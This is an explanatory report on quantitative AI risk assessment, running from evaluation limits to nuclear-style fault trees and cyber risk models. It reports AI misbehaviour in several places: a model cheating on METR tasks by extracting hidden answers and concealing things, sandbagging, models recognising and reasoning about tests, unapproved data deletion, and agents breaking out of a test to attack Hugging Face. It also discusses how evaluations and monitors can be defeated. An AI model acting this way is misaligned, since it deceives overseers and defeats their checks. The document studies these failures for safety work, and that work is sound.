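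The trial is a poor guide to later models. The models tested often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and a model that made fewer such errors could remove one of the main obstacles. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools already make fewer of these errors and that novices will probably get better at using AI. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. It isn't an estimate of the chance of a biological attack either, because they supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project.

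### Scoring a model that cheats

METR tests how well models handle long software tasks. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tests consist of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and the result depended mostly on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

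| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | far beyond the range the tasks can measure |

None of the three methods is satisfactory. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it avoided by using a loophole, which a real project might not have. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Finding hidden source code is also part of what a hacker does, so an assessor who recorded the attempt only as a failed programming task would lose information about cyber risk.

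METR considers none of the values a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, because other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of competing models. This judgement is reasonable, but METR's own test did little to support it, and some of the other evidence came from OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post, although METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result.

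The choice of tasks can affect the results even without cheating. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

### Drawing out hidden ability

A model can also score below its real ability because the testers wrote poor prompts or gave it too little time. It may also underperform deliberately, which AI researchers call sandbagging. An ordinary test, which only sets a task and records the answer, therefore gives a lower bound on what the model can do, as *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) notes, but an argument that the model is safe needs an upper bound.

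To find out whether testers can recover a hidden ability, researchers train a "password-locked" model to do badly unless its instructions contain a password. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepares five models, some that underperform in tests and some decoys, and another team tries to work out which are which.

Earlier work had found that further training (fine-tuning) could bring back a model's hidden ability. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* reports that altering the internal activity of eleven locked models as they ran, without retraining them, worked equally well on multiple-choice reasoning. But these models were fairly small, and the researchers knew that they had hidden abilities. A frontier model that learned to hold back during ordinary training might do so in a different way. If the same methods recovered nothing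 from it, testers would not know whether it had no hidden ability or the methods had failed.

### Models that recognise a test

To hide an ability only from testers, a model must be able to distinguish tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models do this in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each one, such as whether it looked like part of a benchmark. They scored each transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

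The researchers summarise each model's accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. An earlier study by Needham and colleagues found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work.

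These figures depend partly on the method. Li and colleagues found that asking every model the same questions, instead of choosing the best questions for each model, could lower the result by as much as 0.08. All the models also tended to rate transcripts written by Claude models as closer to real use. The differences between models are therefore less certain than the finding that all of them do much better than chance.

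Suppose, using invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. It recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 15% of real conversations for tests. Testers will see misbehaviour in 0.2% of conversations and users in 0.85%, about four times as often. If the model instead recognises 99% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.01% of conversations, while users will still see it in 0.85%, 85 times as often. A safety margin that assumes the real rate is ten times the test rate would be large enough in the first case but too small in the second.

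A model may be able to recognise tests without using that ability. Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, and they treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. That limit assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. There is separate evidence that some models think about being tested without a prompt. Li and colleagues recount that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of runs designed to detect scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such thoughts rose from 20% to 80% during training. When other researchers changed the internal signals associated with this awareness, safety-relevant behaviour changed too, so the awareness affects what at least some models do.

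A model may also take risks because it believes that nothing in a simulation has consequences, in which case the test overstates the danger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) gives this possibility as a reason to measure how often models reason about being graded or monitored. On a set of alignment tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did so more than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, especially when the coding task was impossible.

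Testers check whether a model has recognised a test by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so this method gives only a minimum estimate of how often that happens. The written reasoning would become less useful if models learned to control what they write in it. OpenAI tests for this by giving models rules about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning of about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text), GPT-5.6 Sol followed the rules 1.3% of the time, against 0.4% for GPT-5.5. The rate is low enough for the written reasoning to remain useful evidence for now, but OpenAI does not yet know why it rose.

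### Later tools and training

A test result describes one version of a model with one set of tools. METR has tried to say in advance how far a result applies to later models. After testing GPT-5 in August 2025, it judged that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create risks through automated AI research or through models copying themselves outside human control. In November, it checked one of the successors and found no change in tools, design or training that would alter this judgement (*Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*). The successor's estimated time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend.

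So the earlier result carried over to a later model, and METR had named the kinds of change that would have invalidated it. But results carry over only for short periods. Seven months later, METR's usual method gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon about four times as long, and that was the lowest of the three values. The assumption that earlier results still apply is even weaker for an open-weight model, because outsiders can add tools and training without telling the people who tested it.

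### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Suppose the hardest of 20 tasks takes a person eight hours. A model that can just manage eight-hour tasks and one that can manage 80-hour tasks will both score 20 out of 20. Failures on the harder tasks were evidence of earlier models' limits, but once a model passes every task, the test no longer provides evidence of what it can't do. The model may still be unable to do the real-world work the test represents, if that work is much harder than the tasks.

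Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such a result does not show that the models would have helped much, and the trial by Hong and colleagues, which included leading models from that year, suggests that the average benefit was modest. When tests are inconclusive, a developer with a capability threshold still has to decide whether to act as though the model has crossed it.

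When models score near the maximum on a safety test, the usual remedy is to write a harder one. OpenAI replaced some of these saturated tests with examples from real conversations, choosing cases that its existing models had handled badly. The new tests can again be used to distinguish good models from better ones. But because the cases were chosen to be hard, error rates on them are higher than in ordinary use, so an assessor cannot use those rates directly in a risk estimate.

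### Realistic tests and internal states

Developers have responded to these criticisms by making tests more like the real world. In cybersecurity, testers can use a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must carry out a whole attack instead of solving one puzzle. A failure there is more informative, because real attackers also have to link many steps. OpenAI reports that in its cybersecurity testing, GPT-5.6 Sol could find weaknesses and build parts of an attack but could not complete one unaided against well-defended targets.

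The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The two results don't contradict each other, because few of those agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Hugging Face may not have been as well defended as OpenAI's test targets. But testing agents one at a time on a cyber range would miss what they achieved together. The attack also began in a test, so realistic tests carry risks of their own.

OpenAI tests propensities with a method it calls deployment simulation. The company takes past conversations between users and an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. A second AI system then labels the new replies for bad behaviour. Because the conversations are real, the new model has fewer clues that it is being tested, and OpenAI found almost no reasoning about graders.

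OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with that model's actual record. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT. These errors are small by the standards of AI risk assessment, and the result is some of the best evidence that a test can represent ordinary use. The method also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take seriously unwanted actions in coding work inside OpenAI, such as deleting data without approval, and monitoring of real internal use found an increase of similar size.

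Simulating an agent is harder because its actions change files and other systems, and another model has to imitate the results. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real record from a pair, it picked the simulated one 42% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. A larger limitation is that ordinary conversations contain few of the situations that could lead to a catastrophe. A model might behave well in every ordinary conversation but badly when it first gains control of something important. A sample of normal size would also miss behaviour that occurs once in ten million conversations.

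Researchers can study a model's internal activity to avoid having to trust what it writes. They train a simple program, called a probe, to recognise patterns that accompany deception or awareness of a test. Li and colleagues cite work that found such patterns for test awareness in several openly available models. But *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes for deception work differently from model to model and struggle with kinds of deception they were not built for. Outside testers usually cannot use probes on closed models, because probes require access to the model's internals. For now, a probe that detects deception or test awareness gives researchers good reason to investigate, but one that detects neither is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

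METR was somewhat reassured by how obvious GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was. OpenAI had detected the model cheating and concealing things and had told METR, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. This inference looks weaker after the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' written reasoning in the tests where they misbehaved. METR had also warned that a later model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because training might have taught it to avoid detection.

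No test before release can show whether a well-behaved model has improved or has learned to hide its faults. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore proposes examining the developer as well as the model. Investigators would study incidents inside the company, ask whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment, and assess whether the company's AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.

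## Models that turn scenarios into probabilities

Assessors need a risk model to get a probability from a list of possible failures and a set of test results. The model sets out the steps from a hazard to a harm and gives each step a probability or a range. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, split the work into building scenarios and estimating risk. They find that most AI researchers do one without the other, so detailed scenarios have no numbers, and researchers quantify whatever is easiest to measure. Nuclear engineers first combined the two on a large scale in the 1970s, and assessors can now compare those estimates with 50 years of reactor operation.

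### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400. A team led by MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen tried to estimate how often commercial reactors would have catastrophic accidents, when no large one had yet melted down. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees for this purpose, and as an inspiration for AI risk modelling.

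An event tree starts with an event and traces what could follow. In an example with invented figures, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The tree branches on whether emergency cooling works. If it fails, which happens 1 time in 100, the core melts, and the tree branches again on whether the containment building holds. If containment fails 1 time in 10, the whole sequence has a frequency of 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10, or once in a million reactor-years.

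A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes, and can supply the probability for one branch of an event tree. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. Suppose emergency cooling fails if both pumps fail OR the power supply fails. Each pump fails 5% of the time, and the power supply fails 0.75% of the time. If these failures are independent, both pumps fail together 0.25% of the time, and the chance that cooling fails is 1 − (0.9975 × 0.9925), or about 1%, the figure used in the event tree.

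WASH-1400 estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, and that accidents killing large numbers of people would be far rarer. Its executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites. In 1978 a review group appointed by the Commission and chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It also wanted more attention to fires, earthquakes and accidents that people start. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979, two months before a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted.

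Some of the uncertainty came from failures that are not independent. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around electric cables. The fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to back one another up. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rasmussen's team knew about the problem, and where it could not tell how closely two failures were linked, it took the geometric mean of the two extremes. For two parts that each fail 1 time in 100, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000 if they are independent and 1 in 100 if they always fail together, so the team would have used 1 in 1,000. The midpoint was convenient, but there was no particular reason for the true value to be near it.

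The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Excluding small and early prototype reactors, five cores have melted in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. WASH-1400's estimate implies about one accident in that time. At that rate, the chance of three or more would be about 8%. But the study covered two American designs, and the Chernobyl reactor was a very different Soviet one. American reactors have had one meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and WASH-1400's rate implies about a 22% chance of at least one in that time. The record therefore suggests that the estimate was somewhat optimistic, perhaps by a factor of three to five, but it is too short for us to be sure.

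WASH-1400 did better at identifying which accidents to worry about. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the study found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, coolant escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and the operators made things worse by cutting back the emergency cooling. Fukushima was a common-cause failure, in which one tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

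### Six steps from scenario to estimate

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapt these methods to AI. They calculate risk by multiplying the frequency of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. They have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks.

The first of their six steps is to choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The published lists they use as examples would give 560 combinations, so they keep only the plausible ones with historical precedents, plus a few novel ones. They acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks, but argue that novel ones probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That argument may be reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but it is weaker for catastrophes, where novel attacks may matter most.

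The second step breaks each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the probability of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack. In the earlier ransomware example, 5% of attacks succeeded without AI. Suppose that success requires getting into a network (50%), spreading through it (40%) and locking the files before anyone notices (25%). These probabilities multiply to 5%. If AI raises them to 60%, 50% and 33%, overall success doubles to about 10%. An assessor who looked at each stage separately might miss this doubling because each improvement seems modest.

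Smaller parts are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but Murray and colleagues warn against dividing a scenario too finely. An expert who estimates how often criminals get into a network implicitly counts every way in, while a model that lists the ways individually will leave out those that nobody thought of. Experts may also have different attacks in mind when they estimate different parts, so the combined estimate may not describe any real attack.

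The third step estimates the risk without AI, using historical rates, case studies and advice from specialists. To test whether a specialist would notice mistakes, the researchers sent one cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had altered along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and three errors, and it could not reveal mistakes that the expert and the researchers shared.

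The fourth step is to choose indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that give evidence about the parameters. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. They consider uplift studies and experts' attempts to draw out harmful behaviour more comprehensive, but these are expensive and soon out of date. They look for benchmarks that the research community accepts, that resemble the attack and that the best models have not yet saturated.

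In the fifth step, experts connect the indicators to the parameters. The researchers might ask how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a given task were the hardest one its AI could complete more than nine times in ten. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty and draw a curve from the answers, which lets them estimate the parameter for any AI model with a known score. The experts give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. They discuss and revise their answers before the researchers pool them. One risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

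The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each parameter from the range an expert gave, calculates the annual damage, and repeats this thousands of times. With 10,000 runs, the 500th lowest and 500th highest results mark the ends of a 90% interval. Each run uses only one expert's answers, which keeps that person's optimistic estimates for different stages together.

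For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If an attack will most likely cost $0.5 million but could cost anything from $0.2 million to $10 million, the average is about $2 million, four times the most likely value. The highest value strongly affects the average, and it is also the hardest to estimate. They say their ranges describe uncertainty about the average but not the full variation between individual attacks. They expect this to understate total harm when a few extreme events cause most of it, and they recommend modelling such events separately. Anyone using the method to assess catastrophes would need to do that first.

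### Nine models of cyberattack

The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It divides each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that real attackers use. According to Jackson and colleagues, AI helped attackers in every kind of attack modeled, sometimes by making them more capable and sometimes by letting them attack more often or bringing in people who previously lacked the skill.

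These differences affect which safeguards are useful. Training a model to refuse difficult hacking requests would do little about a group that already has the skills and uses AI to send ten times as many phishing messages, while limits on account activity might do more.

The estimates rest mainly on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which is a thin basis for nine models. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden string. A real attack may also depend on deceiving employees, staying hidden for weeks or collecting a ransom. Murray and colleagues treat the two benchmarks as measures of the same ability, and when they had an AI model estimate uplift from each in turn, the estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. They present this as evidence that the AI estimator is consistent, but it also suggests that the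 second benchmark adds little information to the first.

The AI estimator was an attempt to save experts' time. The researchers had a language model play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and averaged their answers. The estimates closely followed those of only one of the two human groups. The simulated experts were also much more doubtful than the human experts that an AI model that had mastered Cybench would be useful to attackers, because solving puzzles is only part of an attacker's work. They may have been right, but nobody has data on real attacks that would settle the question.

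### Networks of causes

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Murray and colleagues also use one to combine their estimates, but they build it around particular attacks and keep most of the links simple. Jackson, Raman and colleagues model the wider system, including defences, to show whether the risk has crossed a threshold at which someone should act, for example by pausing a release.

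A network's advantage is that it can represent one cause affecting several steps. Suppose an attack has two stages and 10% of attackers are highly skilled. A skilled attacker succeeds at each stage 90% of the time and an unskilled one 5% of the time, so the average success rate at each stage is 13.5%. Multiplying the two rates as if the stages were independent gives an overall probability of success of 1.8%. The true figure is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.05², or 8.3%, because the attackers who pass the first stage are mostly skilled.

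Assessors can also update a network as evidence arrives. If defenders see that someone has passed the first stage, the probability that this attacker is skilled rises from 10% to 67%, and the probability of success at the second stage rises from 13.5% to 62%. Assessors could similarly use a benchmark score or a reported incident to revise several parts of the model at once.

But in a network, an event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of causes. An event with ten needs 1,024, more than any expert could carefully estimate. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. The choice between the two approaches depends partly on the question, since scenario models are better at showing where a safeguard would stop a particular attack, and networks are better at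 showing how a change in one factor affects the whole.

### A study of AI-enabled worms

A computer worm is malicious software that spreads by itself. The two most damaging may have been WannaCry and NotPetya, both in 2017. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both relied on what Halstead and Righetti call elite exploits, programs that can take over widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. The US National Security Agency developed these exploits, and a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked them online. Amateur hackers launched many worms before 2005 but rarely can now because security has improved. AI that could write elite exploits might make amateur attacks common again.

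Halstead and Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, suppose that a study finds that an AI model enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. They also suppose that anyone can download the model and that it has no safeguards. For each of five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, they multiply the probability that the class can launch a worm by the probability that at least one member is willing to. If *pᵢ* is the result for class *i*, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*) … (1 − *p₅*). Multiplying that by the damage from an attack gives the expected loss.

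They estimated the inputs themselves and also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The first round, in July and August 2025, had 13 superforecasters and 8 experts. The second, around the end of the year, had 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts. By all three sets of estimates, the AI capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The researchers also asked the first group for direct estimates of the total risk in 2026, with these median results:

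| Estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, with the AI capability | 41% | 15% |
| Increase over the chance without it | 3.5 times | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, without the AI capability | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, with the AI capability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

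Halstead and Righetti do not believe the $10 billion and $15 billion baselines, which are about ten times the historical average of roughly $1 billion a year. The respondents' own estimates of the chance of a $10 billion worm imply much lower expected damage, $2.4 billion a year for the experts and $1 billion for the superforecasters. Total damage should be somewhat higher than damage from the first big worm, but probably not six to ten times higher, because the largest attacks should cause most of the harm.

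Extreme outcomes may explain part of the gap. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in the year, which adds between $0.95 billion and $9.5 billion to the expected loss. Few people have a considered opinion on whether such a probability should be 0.1% or 0.01%, but the choice can change the expected loss by billions of dollars.

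The experts, the superforecasters and the researchers usually agreed to within a factor of ten on the size of the risk from the first major worm. They disagreed about how willing states would be to attack and how capable mid-level groups are, and so about which attackers would cause the damage. The agreement on the total is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers did not ask respondents how much a worm would cost and instead used their own range of $1 billion to $150 billion for everyone. The respondents had also all read the same 16-page summary.

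The two historical attacks used exploits from the same leak, so they were not independent either. Counting both attacks gives a rate of about 13% a year between 2009 and 2025, while counting the single leak gives about 6%. A similar leak of a capable AI model could help several classes of attacker at once, but the formula treats each class separately.

In the survey, the median expert expected AI to reach the specified capability in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Both forecasts predate Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking skills than its predecessors, and Halstead and Righetti now consider them conservative. The estimate of what the capability would do can still be useful even if the forecast of when it will arrive is wrong, which is a good reason to keep the two questions separate.

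### Exact outputs from soft inputs

A bowtie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree. The accident is in the middle, with its possible causes on the left, its possible consequences on the right, and barriers along the paths on both sides. A preprint posted in June 2026 used one to estimate a 12.8% probability that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. That is remarkably precise for a forecast of an unprecedented event over more than 40 years.

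The model covers six threats, such as an AI that rapidly improves itself. The preprint gives that threat a 15% probability and assumes that three barriers would fail to stop it 60%, 40% and 45% of the time. Multiplying the four figures gives 1.6%. The resulting probabilities for all six threats add up to roughly 12%. Many of the inputs are little more than guesses, often described in the notes as inferred because no source gave a figure.

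The interval is narrow because the simulation draws each of the 23 guessed threat and barrier values separately, from its own range. In most runs some values are too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancel, much as the total of 23 dice is usually close to its average. But the errors in expert guesses may all be in the same direction. Someone who is too optimistic about international regulation may also be too optimistic about shutdown switches.

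In the preprint's own sensitivity analysis, setting all six threats to the low ends of their ranges reduces the result to 8.2%, and setting them to the high ends raises it to 17.9%. Both are outside the 90% interval. If the barriers also move in the same direction, the formula gives about 4% at one extreme and 30% at the other. Those extremes are unlikely, but the ranges were meant to contain the plausible values and don't rule out a shared bias.

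The model miscalculates the average severity after a loss of control. Its figure of only 1.85 out of 10, which is presented as a sign that barriers would prevent most of the harm, has already been multiplied by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Dividing by 12.8% to undo this gives more than 14, which is impossible on a ten-point scale. The formula adds up six consequences that can occur together, so the total is not an average. Running the simulation a thousand times could not reveal the mistake because every run repeated it.

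A simulation can show what a set of assumptions implies, but it does not make those assumptions more certain. The interval from a Monte Carlo model is therefore a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

### When safeguards fail together

The assumption that failures are independent causes the most serious errors when a developer relies on several safeguards. Suppose a harmful request must get past the model's training to refuse, a filter on its answers and a system that monitors accounts, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts.

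Now suppose that once in 1,000 attempts, a single cause defeats all three systems. The attacker might write in an obscure code that none of them was trained to recognise. The chance of joint failure is then about 1 in 1,000 plus 1 in a million, which is about a thousand times higher than before, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would cut the chance of all the safeguards failing independently from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 million, but the total chance of failure would stay at about 1 in 1,000. Making each safeguard ten times better against other attacks would also barely change the total. To reduce it substantially, the developer would have to find and remove the shared weakness, or add a safeguard that works in a different way, such as keeping dangerous material out of the model's training data.

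Testing the safeguards one at a time would probably not reveal that they share a cause of failure. Each would still fail about 1 time in 100, and only about a tenth of those failures would come from the shared cause. Nuclear engineers call this fraction the beta factor and estimate it from maintenance and failure records for equipment such as pumps and valves. AI developers have few comparable records. The 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared failure also would not stay constant, because an attacker who finds a shared weakness will use it repeatedly.

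If an assessor knows only that each of three safeguards fails 1 time in 100, the chance that all three fail could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, it is 1 in a million. WASH-1400 used the geometric mean of the independent and fully dependent cases, which would give 1 in 10,000 here.

Assuming independence can also make a risk look too high. If an attacker has two routes and each works 50% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 75% if they are independent, but only 50% if they always succeed or fail together. Most catastrophe models involve several barriers that must all fail, so the more common error is to underestimate the risk.

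Including every link between parameters would make a model much larger. Five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45, and each pair might be correlated. Jackson and colleagues point out that estimates of these correlations may be too uncertain to be worth including. Murray and colleagues leave out some links, such as the tendency of higher success rates to attract more attackers. A practical compromise is to model the few shared causes that could change the answer, such as the attacker's skill or one AI model that both does the work and checks it, and to report the result with and without them.

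### What the numbers are good for

Halstead and Righetti accept that readers may give numbers more weight than they deserve, but argue that the usual alternative, intuition, is also subject to bias and is harder to examine. If two experts both call a risk "significant", nobody can tell whether they agree, but if one says 1% and the other 20%, they can find the step in the model where they differ. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction of a tenfold rise in cyber damage is much easier to prove wrong than a prediction of a "significant" rise.

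Numbers also help in comparing safeguards. In the ransomware model with AI, suppose one measure cuts the chance of getting into a network from 60% to 30%, and another cuts the number of attackers by a quarter. The first saves $10 million of the $20 million annual loss and the second saves $5 million. If the true damage per attack were five times higher, both savings would be five times larger and the first measure would still be better. The ranking therefore holds even if the damage estimate is far off, though it depends on the estimates of what the two measures achieve.

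A claim that the total risk is below some limit depends on every input, on the links between them, and on whether the scenarios cover all the important routes to harm. A more detailed model can make the claim less reliable by giving the modeller more choices that nobody else will check. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence from forecasting that simple models usually do at least as well as complex ones, especially when data are sparse.

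The charge of false precision is therefore fair when a developer uses one of these models to show that a catastrophe is very unlikely. It is much weaker when the developer uses the model to rank safeguards or decide what to study next. For the worst outcomes, older industries combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that a system must meet. Touzet and colleagues found this in all five they studied, which were nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. They would like the same for AI but doubt that developers can yet guarantee that a system meets such requirements, because nobody can work out from a model's design how it will behave.

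Assessors can test parts of a catastrophe model. The simplest way is to vary each input and see whether the conclusion changes. This takes little work, but it only finds problems with inputs already in the model. Another way is to have separate teams model the same risk without seeing each other's work. If their answers differ widely, at least one is wrong. Agreement is less informative if the teams used the same benchmarks and consulted the same experts.

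Experiments can test individual parameters, preferably after the modellers have written down what they expect. In the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, far fewer participants completed the core tasks than the researchers had planned for, and those with AI did no better than those without. A risk model that used the planning figures would have greatly overestimated both how often the novices succeeded and how much AI helped them.

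Incidents can test the intermediate steps in a model even when the final harm has not occurred. After the Lewis review, the US nuclear regulator began to analyse faults at working plants and estimate how close each had come to damaging the core. These precursors are much more common than meltdowns, so they provide evidence within years instead of centuries. A similar programme for AI could measure how often agents get out of test environments and how often monitoring catches them in time. A model of loss of control written before July 2026 would have needed estimates of both, and the Hugging Face incident would have been a chance to check them.

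Such a programme would need detailed reports. Jackson and colleagues found that existing databases often record incidents but not what the AI system contributed to them, and that companies tend to publicise successes more than failures. Participants in their workshop suggested legal protection for developers who disclose a danger before fixing it. They also suggested an independent body, similar to the one NASA runs for aviation, to collect the reports.

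## Why testing cannot establish very small probabilities

A risk model requires a failure rate for each step. Running the system many times and counting the failures works well for estimating the rate of failures that happen once in a hundred runs. For much rarer failures, the count is usually zero, which is compatible with a wide range of rates, including some that would be disastrous given how heavily people use frontier AI.

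### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time it runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for *p* to find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a test that had no failures. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

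Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* runs without a failure. If the true rate were higher, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. The table applies the rule to a model that people run ten million times a day.

| Clean test runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
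|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 3 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.01, or one every 100 days |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a tester who sees one would need about 4.7 billion runs to support a rate of one in a billion.

The true failure rate may be below the bound, and may even be zero. But suppose the tester starts with no idea of the rate and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 100,000 runs without a failure, the chance that the next 100,000 will also have none is only about one half. At ten million runs a day, users would complete that many runs in less than 15 minutes.

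For catastrophes, a developer may care more about the risk per year than the risk per run. To show that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 years, the developer needs the equivalent of 3,000 years of use without a failure. At ten million runs a day, that is about 11 trillion runs. For a system that people consult only 1,000 times a year, it is three million runs, which may be feasible.

### Why even this flatters the tester

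The rule assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 100,000 runs are 1,000 scenarios repeated 100 times each. If repeats of the same scenario always give the same result, the tester has only 1,000 independent results, and the upper bound is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 100,000.

The rule also assumes that people will use the system the way the tester did. If 1 in 1,000 real requests is of a kind the tests left out, the clean runs provide no direct evidence about those requests. The model could fail on all of them, and the overall failure rate would then be more than 30 times the bound. Attackers make this worse because they look for such requests and repeat the ones that work. A model can also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

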